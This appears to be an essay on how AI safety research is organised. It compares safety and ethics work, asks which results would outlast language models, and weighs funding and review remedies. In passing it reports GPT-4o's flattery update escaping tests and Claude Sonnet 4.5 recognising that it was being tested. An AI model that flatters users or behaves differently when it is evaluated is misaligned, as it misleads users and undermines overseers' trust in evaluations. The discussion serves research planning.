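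Ethics researchers commonly complain that speculation about future catastrophes diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers commonly complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. The paper counts offer little evidence that safety research has crowded out ethics research, since ethics papers at the ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Safety may still have taken funding or political attention that ethics would otherwise have received.

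Many safety researchers already want a broader agenda. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed at a conference, calls for field tests of AI's effects on work, misinformation and privacy. It also calls for research on how well safety tests measure what they claim to, and on how societies can adapt to AI. The published papers contain little research of this kind.

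The present specialisation among researchers is defensible, because an expert on attacks against language models need not also be good at interviewing users. But some failures appear only when people use a product. For example, OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the flattery in its 2025 update to GPT-4o. Safety and ethics researchers may also miss each other's methods if they rarely work together.

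### Reasons to concentrate

There are good reasons to keep studying current language models, although most of these criticisms imply that researchers should spend less time on them. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, so fixing a flaw can prevent harm now. Researchers can also experiment on them. Much of the early theory of AI safety dealt with idealised agents when no capable general-purpose model existed, so theorists had little chance to discover where they were wrong, whereas the sparse autoencoder researchers discovered their mistakes within two years.

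Research on current models also seems to be getting results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that as models have become more capable, they have become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. The essay presents these claims as intuitions, and adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. For instance, models still give way to some deliberate attacks. Better scores could also mislead if models recognise that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

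The history of machine learning partly supports this defence. Concentrating on deep learning after 2012 produced rapid progress because many people could build on each other's results. Concentration could help safety research in the same way, provided that the most dangerous future systems resemble the ones researchers are studying.

### What would survive a change of method

How much the field would lose if they did not depends on what each result assumes about the system. Some results need only a system that acts, while others need one that reads and writes text:

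| Result or technique | What it requires | If another kind of AI replaced language models |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting a system's access and monitoring its actions | A program running on a computer | Would mostly survive |
| Tests of what a system does | Behaviour that people can observe | Would survive, but scores might predict less |
| Findings about flawed rewards | A system that learns from rewards | Would survive for brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects |
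| Theorems about agents in general | A system that meets the theorem's assumptions | Would survive if the assumptions held |
| Linear probes and sparse autoencoders | Access to the system's internal activity | The method might survive, but researchers would have to train new ones |
| Known jailbreaks and defences against them | A system that takes instructions as text | Would mostly be lost |

Reading a model's written reasoning to check for bad intentions works only as long as models do their reasoning in text.

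These are judgements about systems that nobody has built, so they could be wrong in either direction. A test that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that learned in another way. But different systems trained on the same world might represent it similarly, and interpretability results would then carry over better than the table suggests. Researchers could check some of this now by repeating important safety experiments on other kinds of models, such as state-space models and those trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

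How researchers frame a question also affects how long the answer stays useful. A list of 500 prompts that defeat one chatbot may be obsolete within a year, while a study of why training against known attacks fails to prevent new ones could apply to many later systems. Both count as red-teaming, so the share of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how much of the work will remain useful.

### Comparing the remedies

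Replication is the easiest way to find out whether the field is relying on a weak method. Other researchers repeat an important result, compare the method with simpler ones, and try it on different models. The tests of sparse autoencoders did this with few resources and changed how a leading laboratory used its staff. But replication can only compare existing methods, so it would not have produced a learning rule for multilayer networks in 1965.

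Plural evaluation would change how conferences choose papers. Reviewers usually combine several criteria into one overall judgement, which can exclude a very original paper with poor scores. Lotfi and colleagues propose ranking papers separately on each criterion and accepting the best from each list. Suppose a conference has two places and four candidates:

| Paper | Benchmark results | Originality | Average |
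|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Averaging selects B and C. Taking the top paper from each list selects A and D, so the original paper gets in, but B, which is good in both respects, does not. A conference could avoid this by reserving only some of its places for the separate lists. Reviewers would have to judge originality, and they may disagree about that more than about scores. Lotfi and colleagues would treat strong disagreement as a sign that a paper challenges accepted ideas, although reviewers can also disagree because a paper is confusing.

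Reserved funding supports people whose work will look unproductive for several years. The main precedent is CIFAR's programme for neural networks, whose grants did not depend on annual scores. Such funding could also protect work that deserves to fail, so Lotfi and colleagues suggest providing it for a limited time and then checking what became of the work. The limit has to allow for the four or five years a promising method may need to catch up with an established one. Wentworth would go further and recruit people with the skills of someone with a physics doctorate into a community largely separate from the existing field. Separation might protect unusual ideas, but it would also make good criticism easier to ignore.

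Small grants spread the same money over many unpopular approaches. If each of 20 projects has an independent 5 percent chance of producing something important, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The figure would be lower if the projects shared a mistaken assumption, so funders would need approaches that differ from each other as well as from the mainstream. A partial lottery could help. Lotfi and colleagues recommend choosing at random among proposals of nearly equal quality, because reviewers often rely on the same shortcuts and so make the same mistakes. Small grants are less suitable for ideas that need large models or years of training before they produce any result.

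None of these remedies would automatically bring safety and ethics researchers together. Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and benchmarks that require a model both to resist attacks and to treat groups fairly. The fairness example shows that such a benchmark would still need an agreed definition of fairness. Joint projects may be easier to start. Interpretability researchers could help investigate why a deployed system treats some users worse, and ethics researchers could help safety teams find out what those users want from it.

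Funders can start replications immediately and expect results within months. Long-term support for hard problems needs more preparation, because a project that has produced nothing after three years may be a failure or an early version of something important. Before the funding begins, funders and researchers could agree on what they would expect to learn in the first three years even if the main idea did not work.
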